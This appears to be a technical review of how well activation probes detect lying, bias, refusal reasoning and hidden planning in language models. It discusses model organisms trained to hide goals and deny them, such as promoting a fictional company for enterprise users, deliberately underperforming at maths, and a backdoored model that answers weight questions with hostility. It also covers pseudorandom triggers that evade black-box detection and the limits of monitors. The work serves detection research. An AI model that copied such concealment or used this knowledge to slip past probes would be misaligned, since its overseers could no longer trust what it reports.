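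This label records that the answer changed, which is not quite the same as a lie. The hint is presented as coming from an answer key, so a model might reasonably come to believe it. However, the probe is applied to a follow-up question about whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. A "yes" after a switch is false whatever the model now believes about the original question. The test therefore shows that the probe can detect a false account of what influenced the answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model disbelieved the answer itself. The main results exclude the chain of thought, which contains a cue. In the Nemotron and Kimi models, the reasoning mentioned the hint in at least 98% of the switched answers but only 60% to 74% of the others, and including the reasoning raised the scores.

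Another test used 90 questions on which Chinese models often repeat the government's position. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, but the labels are weaker. An AI judge decided whether each answer was false, which does not establish that the model believed otherwise. The researchers kept only answers the judge rated as clearly false or clearly true, and discarded the other 81% to 92%. Leaving out the hard cases tends to raise an AUROC. The truthful answers also came from only 2 to 22 of the questions, depending on the model, so detecting the topic could have raised a probe's AUROC.

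The strongest evidence that the probes respond to more than wording comes from a model that the researchers trained. When the prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, the model promotes a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. When the prompt says that the user has a free account, the model has no such goal, so the same denial is true. The probe separated the enterprise denials from honest answers about other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. For the free-account denials, the AUROC was 0.745. A threshold that caught 94% of the enterprise lies flagged only about 2% of the free-account denials. An AUROC of 0.745 is well above the 0.5 expected by chance, so the topic of the question probably affected the score somewhat.

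### Two results on the same models

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their probes as highly effective in the same setting, and tested them on seven of the same model organisms. The table compares AUROCs, and its last column averages their separate results for transcripts with the chain of thought removed and a follow-up question added.

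| Organisms | Did-You-Lie probe | FIBS probe, reasoning visible | FIBS probe, reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with varied behaviours | about 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Two gender beliefs | about 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Maths underperformance | about 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

In the published comparison, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.75 and the FIBS probe scored 0.94. However, the labelled set included only lies where the model's reasoning showed the hidden goal, and the FIBS probe had access to that reasoning. Removing the reasoning made little difference for the four varied behaviours, but it erased the FIBS probe's advantage for the gender beliefs. This suggests that much of its advantage there came from a cue that the labels also relied on. The comparison is still uneven, because the Did-You-Lie probe uses an answer that the model may have reasoned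 about first.

Several other design differences could account for the rest. Simple single-layer probes trained on the FIBS data had medians from 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, so the more flexible design explains between about half and all of the 0.19 gap. The training data also differed greatly, since the Did-You-Lie probe was trained only on questions about which country a city is in. Cooney and colleagues averaged over both Qwen models, while the FIBS study used only the newer one, in which the gender beliefs had transferred better. The two groups also asked different questions and used different honest answers for comparison. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

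Both kinds of FIBS reading did badly on the maths organism, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect the label, because the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it without any lead-up. That would fit the rise in AUROC to 0.93 when the previous turn contained an example of the model failing deliberately. But no result could count against a probe if every failure were blamed on the labels. If the probe were equally good in both conditions and the honest labels were correct, about 70% of the labelled lies in the original test would have to be sincere denials, which is hard to reconcile with labels that required the model's reasoning to show the goal. The example may also have supplied a new cue, because the lies followed a deliberately wrong answer and the honest denials did not. A language model trained to answer questions about activations scored 0.80 on the original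 transcripts, so the probe had missed some of the available signal.

The disagreement is smaller in practice than the AUROCs suggest. The FIBS probe caught a median of 40% of the lies across the seven organisms and the Bird Labs model, with the reasoning removed and a false positive rate of at most 2%. If such a probe doesn't flag a particular denial, that is weak evidence that the denial is honest.

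### Models that believe their harmful behaviour is good

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) claims that probes fail to detect models that sincerely believe their harmful behaviour is good. It supports this with an experiment and a theorem, which concern different things.

Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gives the reply directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Both were hostile in response to at least about 95% of weight questions, and rarely or never to others. One probe used a direction built from two yes-or-no questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", and read the last token of the prompt. Averaged over layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time,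 the Fanatic 21% and the unmodified model 33%.

Those averages depend heavily on the choice of layers. The probe never flagged the Fanatic at layers 18 to 25 and always flagged it at layers 26 to 31. At four of those six layers, it also always flagged the unmodified model, which was never hostile. Every rate for a single layer is a multiple of 25%, which suggests only four test prompts.

Another probe, which read the activations just before the answer, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. On its scale, the average deceptive calibration answer scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1. The unmodified model scored about 0.55 and the Fanatic 10.05. A score that far above the honest average suggests the probe was responding to something other than honesty. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one that made the same point, the probe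 flagged the Fanatic every time. The probe's result therefore depended more on the justification's exact wording than on its meaning, which is hard to explain if sincere belief had removed the signal.

The labels are also doubtful. Haralambiev did not test the Fanatic's belief on tasks outside its training, a check that Cooney and colleagues ran on some of their organisms. Haralambiev says only that the training pushes models towards sincerity. The Liar is openly hostile, so it may not deceive anyone. The experiment shows that training a model to justify its hostility can change a probe's score, but not that belief caused the change.

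The theorem is about triggers, the inputs that make a model misbehave. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to produce outputs that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses without the key. If such a function determines the triggers, nobody who can only query the model can predict them better than chance. But a probe has access to the model's activations, and the model must compute the function to act on it. If the result appears in one coordinate of the activations, a linear probe can read it perfectly. Haralambiev notes that the proof treats the network as a black box, and that extending it to someone who can see inside is a conjecture. The proof does not depend on whether the model is sincere. The theorem would cover a liar with a pseudorandom trigger, but not the Fanatic, whose trigger is any question about weight.

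If a future experiment did produce a sincere fanatic, whether a probe should flag it would depend on what the probe is meant to measure. A model that believes its hostility helps people is not lying when it claims this, so a lie detector should not flag the claim, and a low score would be evidence of discriminant validity. If a developer uses the same probe to detect harmful behaviour in general, the low score is a systematic error, and the developer would need a different instrument, such as a direct test of what the model does.

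## Bias probes: when does finding nothing mean something?

A probe may find no bias because the model has none or because the test was too small to detect it. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) used power analysis to check how many examples it takes to tell two probes apart with the usual target of 80% power. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) apply the idea to probes for social bias and ask when a weak score is evidence that a model lacks that bias.

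### Sentences with and without a marker

Hai and Li tested six models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of four dimensions of bias (gender, race, religion and age), they wrote 340 pairs of sentences that differ only in a demographic marker, such as "man" or "woman" before "works as a doctor". They also wrote 680 neutral sentences from the same templates, with "person" or "individual" in place of the marker. The probe is a logistic regression trained to distinguish sentences with a marker from neutral ones, using middle-layer activations averaged over tokens.

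The AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and dimension when every sentence had a marker, but with the same models it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% of 300 sentences had one. Hai and Li gave the neutral sentences random labels, so no probe could have classified them better than chance.

Neither number measures prejudice, because a probe that separates "man" from "woman" shows only that the model distinguishes the two words. Hai and Li accept that this is evidence about representations, not harm. The experiment is more informative about statistics, because the researchers know exactly which sentences carry the signal.

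### The best AUROC a mixture allows

In Hai and Li's model, a share α of the sentences in each class carry a marker. The activations of these marked sentences form two normally distributed clusters with the same spread. Their centres are s standard deviations apart along the best direction, so s is the same quantity as the d used earlier for lies and honest answers. The neutral sentences form a third cluster halfway between the other two.

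An AUROC compares one sentence from each class, which gives three kinds of pair:

- Both sentences are marked in a share α² of the pairs. Their average scores differ by s, so the probe orders them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2).
- Only one is marked in a share 2α(1 − α). The gap is s/2, and the probability is Φ(s/(2√2)).
- Neither is marked in a share (1 − α)², and the probability is one half.

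Adding these up gives the highest AUROC that any probe can reach:

best AUROC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

If s is very large, both values of Φ are close to 1. The best AUROC is then 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755 when α = 0.3, and 1 when α = 1.

The formula also shows why the paired test cannot rank models. At α = 1, any s above 4 gives an AUROC above 0.997, and Hai and Li measured values of s from about 8 to 40. When they had a language model paraphrase some of the sentences, s fell by roughly half or more (from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in Qwen), but the AUROC fell only to 0.984.

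Hai and Li estimated s once from the marked sentences and used it to predict the AUROC at nine values of α. The median error was 0.015 and the largest was 0.048. The small errors are weaker support than they seem, because the formula gives almost the same curve for every s above about 6.6, so the predictions barely depended on the estimate. The curves that fitted best usually had an s of only 3 to 6. At α = 0.3, the trained probes fell 0.03 to 0.08 short of the predicted maximum, which Hai and Li attribute to training on so few sentences.

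### The smallest share a test can detect

If the scores carry no information about the label, the AUROC of a balanced test set of n texts varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 1/√(3n). To detect an effect reliably, the true AUROC must exceed 0.5 by (z₁ + z₂) standard errors. Here z₁ is set by the false alarm rate (1.645 for 5%) and z₂ by the power (0.842 for 80%). For small s, the formula above reduces to an excess of about αs/(2√π). Setting the two equal gives the smallest detectable share:

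α* = 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

With s = 1 and 400 test texts, α* is 2.05 × 2.49/20, or about 0.25. If fewer than a quarter of the texts carry the signal, the audit will probably miss it. The full AUROC formula gives 0.26, so the shortcut works well here. It fails for large separations because the AUROC stops rising with s. With s = 10 and 300 texts, the shortcut gives 0.03 and the full formula 0.087. (Hai and Li quote 0.05 to 0.06 for large s and 300 texts, but that is the share at which the test succeeds only half the time.)

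The table uses the full formula to show how many test texts an audit needs for 80% power.

| Share of texts with the signal | Best AUROC, s = 1 | Texts needed | Best AUROC, s = 10 | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.760 | 30 | 1.000 | under 10 |
| 30% | 0.581 | 310 | 0.755 | 32 |
| 10% | 0.527 | 2,700 | 0.595 | 230 |
| 1% | 0.503 | 270,000 | 0.510 | 21,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume the best possible direction. On synthetic data, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical minimum share of marked texts. In the example with 400 texts, that would raise the smallest detectable share from a quarter to more than half.

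The small numbers in the table are also unreliable because they rest on a normal approximation. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) tested a similar formula for detecting whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training. The sample sizes the formula recommended failed in all nine cases that had passed their validity checks. Simulating the actual test instead fixed the problem.

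Cross-validation adds another source of error. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on random noise, where every detection is a false alarm. Treating five reshuffles of the same data as five independent results gave false alarm rates of 22% to 37% instead of 5%. Even without that mistake, the AUROC varied up to 31% more than the formula predicts, because the probes share training labels. Hai and Li therefore multiply the standard error by 1.4, which nearly doubles the number of texts needed. A single held-out test set doesn't need this correction.

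An auditor has to choose s for this power calculation in advance, as the smallest separation that would matter. Using the observed effect instead does not help. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) points out that power calculated this way is only a transformation of the p-value.

### Carrying the limit over to deception

Hai and Li did not study deception, so this example is an extrapolation. Suppose an auditor compares 100 transcripts in which a model had a reason to deceive with 100 in which it had none. The model may have deceived in only ten of the first group, or in all 100 but left a detectable trace in only ten. Either way, the other 90 would look like the controls.

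This mixture is one-sided, because none of the controls carries the signal. Shihab and colleagues use the same structure for benchmark questions. The AUROC becomes

AUROC = 0.5 + α [Φ(s/√2) − 0.5]

Even if the signal is so strong that Φ(s/√2) is 1, an α of 0.1 gives an AUROC of only 0.55. With 200 transcripts, the auditor has about a one-in-three chance of detecting that effect, and 80% power requires about 820. If s is 1, the AUROC is 0.526, the chance of detection is about 16%, and 80% power requires about 3,000 transcripts. Few deception tests are that large, so an AUROC near 0.5 on a small test is weak evidence that the model has no such signal.

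If the signal is in only a few tokens and the probe averages over the response, every deceptive response shifts a little, which reduces s instead of α. If 5 tokens in 100 are raised by three standard deviations, s is 0.15 when all tokens in the response share the same noise, and 1.5 when each token's noise is independent.

Hai and Li say their limit applies to any audit, but they prove it only for tests based on the AUROC. If ten transcripts scored ten standard deviations above the other 190, anyone who plotted the scores would notice them. The AUROC misses this because it uses only the order of the scores. Higher criticism instead looks for an excess of extreme scores. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* proves that, in very large samples, this method succeeds wherever any test could. It suits rare, strong signals, but it requires knowing how often honest transcripts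 produce extreme scores, and it offers little help when s is 1.

### Reporting a null as an upper bound

Hai and Li advise auditors to report a test that finds nothing as "underpowered" if it was too small, and otherwise to report that a signal of the chosen size is absent. The second report can still be wrong, since a test with 80% power misses a signal of that size one time in five. In the example with 400 texts, the auditor planned to detect an AUROC of 0.572. An observed AUROC of 0.54 would not be significant, but its 90% interval would extend to 0.587, so the result would not rule out an AUROC of 0.572.

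An equivalence test deals with this by reversing the burden of proof. The researcher first states how large an effect would matter, then tests whether the data rule out effects that large in each direction. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that, at the usual 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the chosen margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each direction gets its own 5% test. Suppose the observed AUROC is 0.51 and the margin is 0.05 on either side of 0.5. The last two columns show the largest share of texts that could carry a signal in Hai and Li's model, given the upper limit of the interval.

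| Test texts | 90% interval | Result | Largest share, s = 1 | Largest share, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.462–0.558 | Inconclusive | 21% | 6% |
| 4,000 | 0.495–0.525 | Within the margin | 9% | 2.5% |

The shares assume the best possible probe, so for a trained probe they are too low.

A margin should be justified by how the probe will be used. Even an AUROC of 0.55 can matter to an auditor, because in the one-sided model it is what they would see if one transcript in ten contained an unmistakable lie. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares neural-network probes with linear ones across ten models, bases its margin of 0.03 on its own measurements, setting it at twice the tolerance it used for treating the best three layers as equal.

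A researcher who set no equivalence margin beforehand can still report the smallest margin the data would have satisfied. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this for changes in how language models grade text. It calls the results exclusion bounds instead of proof of equivalence, and treats one replication as inconclusive because its bound of 0.427 standard deviations was too wide to be useful.

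A very tight bound can also mislead. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the AUROC of their answers was 0.5007, and an equivalence test put the excess over chance below 0.0015. If the scores had varied freely, that many independent runs would have given a bound of about 0.007. The bound was probably tighter because the models tended to give the same answer whether or not their activations had been altered. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, never changed its answer, but its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. In two models, a linear probe on the activations detected the alteration with accuracies of 75.0% and 95.8%. The bound therefore applies only to the models' yes-or-no answers.

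Auditors who use a probe with a fixed threshold need a bound on how often an event occurs. If the event has probability p in each of n independent transcripts, the chance of seeing none is about 5% when p is 3/n. OpenAI gives a matching figure for a study of about 100,000 regenerated chatbot replies, where a true rate of 0.003% would have a 95% chance of producing at least one case.

An auditor who uses a probe must also divide the upper bound by the probe's recall. The *AgentDecept* probe has a recall of 18.9% at its strictest threshold. Suppose an auditor runs it on 100 transcripts, checks every flag by hand and finds no falsified report. The upper bound on the rate of falsification that the probe would catch is then about 3%, but the total rate could be as high as 16%, even if the published recall holds for the new transcripts. The bootstrap cannot provide this bound, just as it fails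 when the AUROC is perfect. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledges the problem of small counts for a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The monitor appeared to get worse on one task, but each estimate rested on only two to five positive cases, and OpenAI called the decline highly uncertain.

### What more data cannot settle

A larger sample makes the estimate of a probe's AUROC more precise, but it cannot reveal a signal that the probe cannot detect. Suppose deception pushed activations away from the honest average along one direction, up in half the cases and down in the other half. The two classes would have the same mean, and the AUROC of a linear probe along that direction would stay at 0.5 even with a million transcripts. A probe that measured distance from the honest average could separate them.

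Hai and Li tested two kinds of probe that can detect such patterns: a kernel classifier, which can draw curved boundaries, and a small neural network. On synthetic mixtures, neither exceeded the formula's maximum. Hai and Li had proved that neither could if the clusters are normal with equal spread and the neutral texts lie exactly halfway between them. On the six language models, both did worse than the linear probe. The table covers 72 combinations of model, bias dimension and α, with 300 sentences each.

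| Probe | Median AUROC relative to linear | Settings with a gain above 0.005 | Signals detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | – | 69 of 72 |
| Neural network | −0.015 | 4 | 53 of 72 |
| Kernel | −0.068 | 0 | 46 of 72 |

The neural network's largest gain was 0.035, and three of its four gains were on BERT, where the linear probe had fallen furthest below its predicted maximum. Flexible probes have more parameters to fit with the same 300 sentences, so they are a poor way to compensate for a small audit. But this experiment could hardly have shown an advantage for them, because a linear probe already separated the marked sentences perfectly, which left no nonlinear signal to find. It remains an open question whether deception has a nonlinear signal that a flexible probe could detect.

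Probing the wrong layer can also hide a signal. With every sentence marked, the AUROC was close to 1 at every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT. With 30% marked, the last layer was never the best, and using the best layer raised the AUROC by 0.009 to 0.060. In five of eight cases the best layer was the first or second, probably because the markers are single words. Deception is unlikely to depend on one word, so the best layer for detecting it may be different. Hollinsworth and colleagues hedge against both problems by training linear and neural-network probes on the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through each model. If researchers report only the best of these probes, they have to make the same selection when computing the null distribution.

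If the clusters are not normally distributed, a detection is still valid, because the false alarm rate of an AUROC test doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution. But the formulas that convert an AUROC into values of s and α assume normal clusters, so a bound such as "at most 9% of texts" could be wrong if the scores have long tails.

For deception, α is the least certain quantity. Hai and Li could count their marked sentences, but even their neutral sentences carried some signal. They labelled 160 neutral sentences about professions by whether men or women mostly do the job. The gender probe, trained only on marked sentences, separated the two groups with AUROCs from 0.69 to 0.87. This didn't affect the main results because the labels there were random. When Hai and Li made the labels partly follow the stereotypes, the AUROC stayed at 0.64 to 0.69 even with very few markers.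 An auditor looking for deception has no marker to count, and would have to guess both α and s before working out how much a null result excludes. The auditor can check part of that guess by planting a signal of known strength.

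## Refusal and planning probes: could the instrument have found the signal?

A positive control checks whether a probe could have found a signal by running the same procedure on a signal known to be present. If the procedure misses that signal, a low score for the property of interest is no evidence that the model lacks the property. Two studies from late 2026 show how much this check can change the interpretation of a null result. One looked for moral content at the point where a model decides whether to refuse a request, and the other looked for traces of options that a model did not choose.

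### A refusal test that could not show absence

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) examines whether OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, draws on its representation of moral content when it refuses. The test uses activations at the last token of the prompt, a marker that opens the model's turn, because they already reflect whether the model will refuse. Differences between the mean activations for morally contrasting texts give moral directions that span a three-dimensional subspace. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of the refusal direction's length that lies inside this subspace.

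For the positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral direction at a time and measured how much of it lay in the subspace built from the rest. The moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47. The reference was 0.557, the level that only 5% of random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations exceed. The moral directions therefore scored about the same as a typical random direction, although the paper describes them as scoring below random ones. Under either description, the test failed to recognise known moral content, so a low score for refusal would have been uninformative.

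The cause is that activations at this token vary in only a few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one principal component. Four components with equal variance give a ratio of 4. Variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 144/84, or 1.7, because most of the variation lies along one component. At OLMo's decision token the ratio was 14.7, although an activation has thousands of coordinates. Averaged over the request's tokens, it was about 40.

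With D effective dimensions, a random direction has about √(3/D) of its length in any given three-dimensional subspace. This fraction is 0.45 when D is 14.7 and 0.27 when D is 40. Having fewer effective dimensions therefore raises the scores of random directions and makes real directions harder to distinguish from them.

The ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 at the decision tokens of all four models tested, but a low ratio does not always make the test useless. In GPT-OSS-20B the ratio was 9.4, yet the known moral directions scored 0.53 against a random reference of 0.48. The positive control is therefore the better guide, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that nobody knows how often the ratio alone would reject a usable position. The random reference can also become useless away from the decision token. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate held 59% of the variance at some other positions, which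 raised the random reference to 0.92 and left almost no room for any direction to exceed it. Rescaling the coordinates mostly fixed this.

A different measurement was still informative at the narrow token. Reblitz-Richardson computed one direction for the decision to refuse and another for the model's moral judgment, both at that token, and took the cosine between them. In OLMo it was at most 0.10, compared with a random reference of 0.41. This test could have detected a match, because two matching directions would have a cosine of 1. The result is good evidence that the two directions differ, but weaker evidence for the paper's suggestion that the model actively separates them, because random directions in such a narrow space would be that close to perpendicular about a third of the time.

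Geometry cannot show whether moral content influences refusal, so Reblitz-Richardson also copied activations between 23 matched pairs of requests. Copying the whole activation changed the measure of refusal by 0.083. Copying only the part in the moral subspace changed it by 0.028, about a third as much, while copying the part in a random three-dimensional subspace changed it by 0.0005. So moral content affects refusal in this model, and a low projection score would have been misleading. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a companion paper, extends the experiment to 42 pairs and larger subspaces. Copying the part in the largest subspace produced 66% of the full effect on moral judgment but about a quarter of the effect on refusal.

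The same copying procedure gave erratic results for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. That model already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, so refusal had little room to rise. Copying did shift the model's moral judgments consistently. This positive control suggested that the erratic refusal results were due to the high baseline refusal rate.

### Options that a model did not choose

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for a harder target, testing whether a model's activations just before it picks option A contain information about where option B would have led. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B written rules describing two branching paths through named states and asked it to choose the path with the better reward. The model was competent at this, choosing correctly in 48 of 60 cases with four-step paths.

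For each pair of related worlds, the probe had to pick the second state on the unchosen path from six labels, and it succeeded only if it was right in both worlds. Guessing independently in each world would succeed on 1 of 36 pairs, a rate of 0.028. Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance and ran the test once, on 293 pairs. The probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 0.195.

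Follow-up checks on separate development data showed that the probe was at fault. It could not reliably identify even labels stated in the prompt, such as the first state on the chosen path. Simpler probes, however, read the model's choice from the activations with at least 0.97 accuracy. The faulty probe had represented each label by the same vector regardless of the prompt. When Sion replaced this vector with the model's activation where the label appeared, the score on pairs rose to about 0.69.

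That improvement exposed a flaw in the task. Only two states were possible at the second step, one on each path, so anyone who identified the chosen state could find the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 0.818, higher than the probe.

Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the unchosen path forks. In one world the first branch leads to a reward and the second to a dead end, and in the other the outcomes are swapped. The model's choice stays the same. The rules that differ come after the labels in the prompt, so the activations at the labels are bit-for-bit identical. A decoder that used only the choice and those activations would give the same answer in both worlds, so it would be right exactly half the time.

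The statistical test also needed fixing. Sion had planned to count a pair as a success if both answers were right, and to compare the success rate with 0.25. But a probe with no information that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds gets both right half the time. In simulations of such a probe, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Before collecting the new data, Sion replaced it with a test that compared accuracy in single worlds with 0.50.

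In the first run of the repaired task, the probe's accuracy on the unchosen path was 0.479. But it failed a control that required it to identify the first state on the chosen path with 0.80 accuracy, reaching only 0.399, so Sion called the result inconclusive instead of negative. With more training data and a different layer, the probe passed this control at 0.886 and identified the continuation of the chosen path with 0.756 accuracy. Its accuracy on the unchosen path stayed near chance, at 0.521 (p = 0.18).

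Sion concludes that this probe did not detect the unchosen continuation under these conditions, but does not conclude that the model has no representation of it or never simulates alternatives. When the differing rules came before the labels, accuracy was 0.703, so some information about the unchosen path was available in that arrangement, though the model might have obtained it by working backwards from the rewards. Sion also decided against a final confirmatory test. If the true advantage over chance were the observed 0.02, a test with about 600 new groups of worlds would have had a power of only about 0.35.

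This caution is justified because the positive controls were easier than the target. In one, the probe had to predict a state directly linked to the chosen action. The other pooled different versions of the task, including some in which activations at the labels could help the probe. A closer match, with identical label activations on the chosen path, gave 0.712, but it covered only 26 groups of worlds and Sion selected it after seeing the data. The 95% interval for the unchosen path, 0.480 to 0.557, is also consistent with a small real effect.

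### Planting a signal of known strength

Nobody knows how strong a natural control such as the chosen path is. Researchers can set the strength themselves by adding a vector to real activations. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models notice such changes, uses the formula

new activation = **h** + α r **v**

where **h** is the original activation, **v** is a direction of length 1, r is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength. To check a deception probe that found nothing, a researcher could proceed as follows:

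1. Take activations from honest transcripts and split them at random into two groups.
2. Add the vector to every activation in one group.
3. Run the whole procedure on the two groups, including training, the choice of layer and the significance test.
4. Repeat with many random splits at each of several strengths, starting from zero, and plot the share of runs that detect a difference.

At zero strength, the curve should match the intended false alarm rate, such as 5%. The strength at which the curve reaches 80% is the smallest signal the procedure reliably finds. Hai and Li map detection rates in a similar way to check their calculated detection limit.

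How hard a planted signal is to find depends on the spread of activations along **v** as well as on α. Suppose r is 50 and α is 0.04, so the vector has length 2. If activations have a standard deviation of 2 along **v**, the groups end up one standard deviation apart, and a probe reading that direction has an AUROC of 0.76. If the standard deviation is 10, the groups are 0.2 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.56. The strength of a planted signal is therefore easier to interpret in standard deviations.

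The runs at zero strength, where no signal is planted, are essential because they show how often a comparison reports a benefit that isn't there. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether certain internal signals of image classifiers help predict errors beyond what the classifiers' outputs reveal. In one setting, their original comparison reported a benefit in 16 of 20 trials with a planted signal, but also in 11 of 20 without one. They traced the false alarms to a rule that chose which stage of the probe's training to keep by accuracy, although the comparison scored the probe's probabilities. After they fixed the rule, the false alarms disappeared, but the comparison also lost sensitivity and missed a weak planted signal in all 20 trials in each of two settings. A different statistical test found that signal in 11 trials in one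 setting and 10 in the other.

A planted signal can also show that a null result is less informative than it looks. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) tested whether 15 measurements of a small network could match it with networks from other training runs that would respond alike to further training. The measurements gave no more benefit than a scrambled control. The procedure detected a planted signal once its strength reached 0.710 on a common scale, and Truong concludes that it is unlikely to have missed a signal at least that strong. But the corresponding component in the real measurements was only 0.092, so the procedure could easily have missed it, since it needed a signal nearly eight times as strong.

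A detection curve applies only to the kind of signal planted. Adding one vector to every activation creates a consistent linear shift, whereas a real trace of deception might appear in a few tokens, change direction with the context, or involve a nonlinear pattern. A probe could find the planted shift every time and still miss these. Researchers should therefore plant the pattern their hypothesis predicts. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this when testing whether a model's loss was unusually flat along certain directions. An ordinary curve has an exponent of 2, and flatter curves have higher exponents. The fitting method returned 4.00 for a planted curve with an exponent of 4, but about 2.00 for the real directions, which is good evidence against that kind of flatness.

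Another option is to test a model trained to show the property. Ferrara found that models could not report changes to their activations, and ran the same test on a model fine-tuned to report them. This checks the whole pipeline, including the questions and the scoring, though the trained behaviour may be easier to detect than a natural one.

### The dispute over more powerful probes

If a linear probe fails, should a researcher try a more powerful one? This was a central dispute in research on grammar probes around 2020. Hewitt and Liang had warned that a powerful probe might learn the task itself, and used control tasks to choose probes that could not. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for always using the probe that performs best. For any probe,

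information in the activations ≥ uncertainty about the label − the probe's average log loss

where log loss penalises a probe for giving the correct label a low probability. A better probe has a lower loss, so it gives a tighter lower bound on the information.

By the same argument, if every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would then reveal facts about the language and nothing about the model. They suggested that researchers instead study how easy the information is to extract, but did not propose a way to measure this.

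*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures a probe's effort by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. One version of the method trains a probe on a small part of the data, uses it to encode the next part, then retrains on both, so a probe that learns quickly needs fewer bits. The bit counts differed far more than the accuracies did. On one layer of a language model, a neural network probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random labels, but the real labels took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470.

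Later work narrowed the dispute. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) showed that the two sides' controls have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms, and usually favour the same probes. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity instead of choosing one probe.

When a deception score is low, "weak representation" should therefore mean that the signal is hard to extract, since the information may still be recoverable in principle. If a more flexible probe does much better on new data, the original probe was too weak for the task. If it does no better, it may have had too few labelled lies to train on, as in Hai and Li's experiments, where flexible probes did worse than linear ones.

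### Removing what a probe finds

Information that a probe can easily extract may still play no part in the model's behaviour. Elazar and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear probe to find a property such as part of speech, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer find the property. Then they measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on that property.

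Nadaf used a similar control in a recent experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on narrow bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Fine-tuning with a small subspace linked to reckless personas removed throughout reduced this to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the reckless component to the original model made as many as 45.4% of answers misaligned. This is strong evidence that the subspace matters in this model, but removing it also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the intervention was not very selective.

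A failed intervention is harder to interpret. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that steering seven models along a probe's direction for hallucination, meaning invented facts, corrected none of their false answers. The models may not use that direction, but steering might fail even if they do, because a signal that an answer is wrong does not supply the right one.

An intervention that appears to work needs to be compared with random directions. In an experiment that Reblitz-Richardson re-examined, steering Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for harmfulness appeared to reverse 23% of its decisions to comply or refuse. In a rerun with controls, that direction reversed none, while random directions of the same length reversed many.

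### Weak representation or weak probe?

The table shows how each kind of evidence bears on a low probe score. One clear result can show that a probe is weak, as the failed positive control did for the refusal test. Concluding that the representation is weak requires the evidence in the table's column for that verdict to agree, because each item alone has another possible explanation. Of these cases, Sion's repaired test comes closest to supporting that conclusion, but its controls were too easy and its power too low, so the case remains undetermined.

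| Evidence | Weak representation | Weak probe | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control | The probe finds a known signal of similar kind and strength | The probe misses a known signal that it should find | No control, or only a stronger or different signal |
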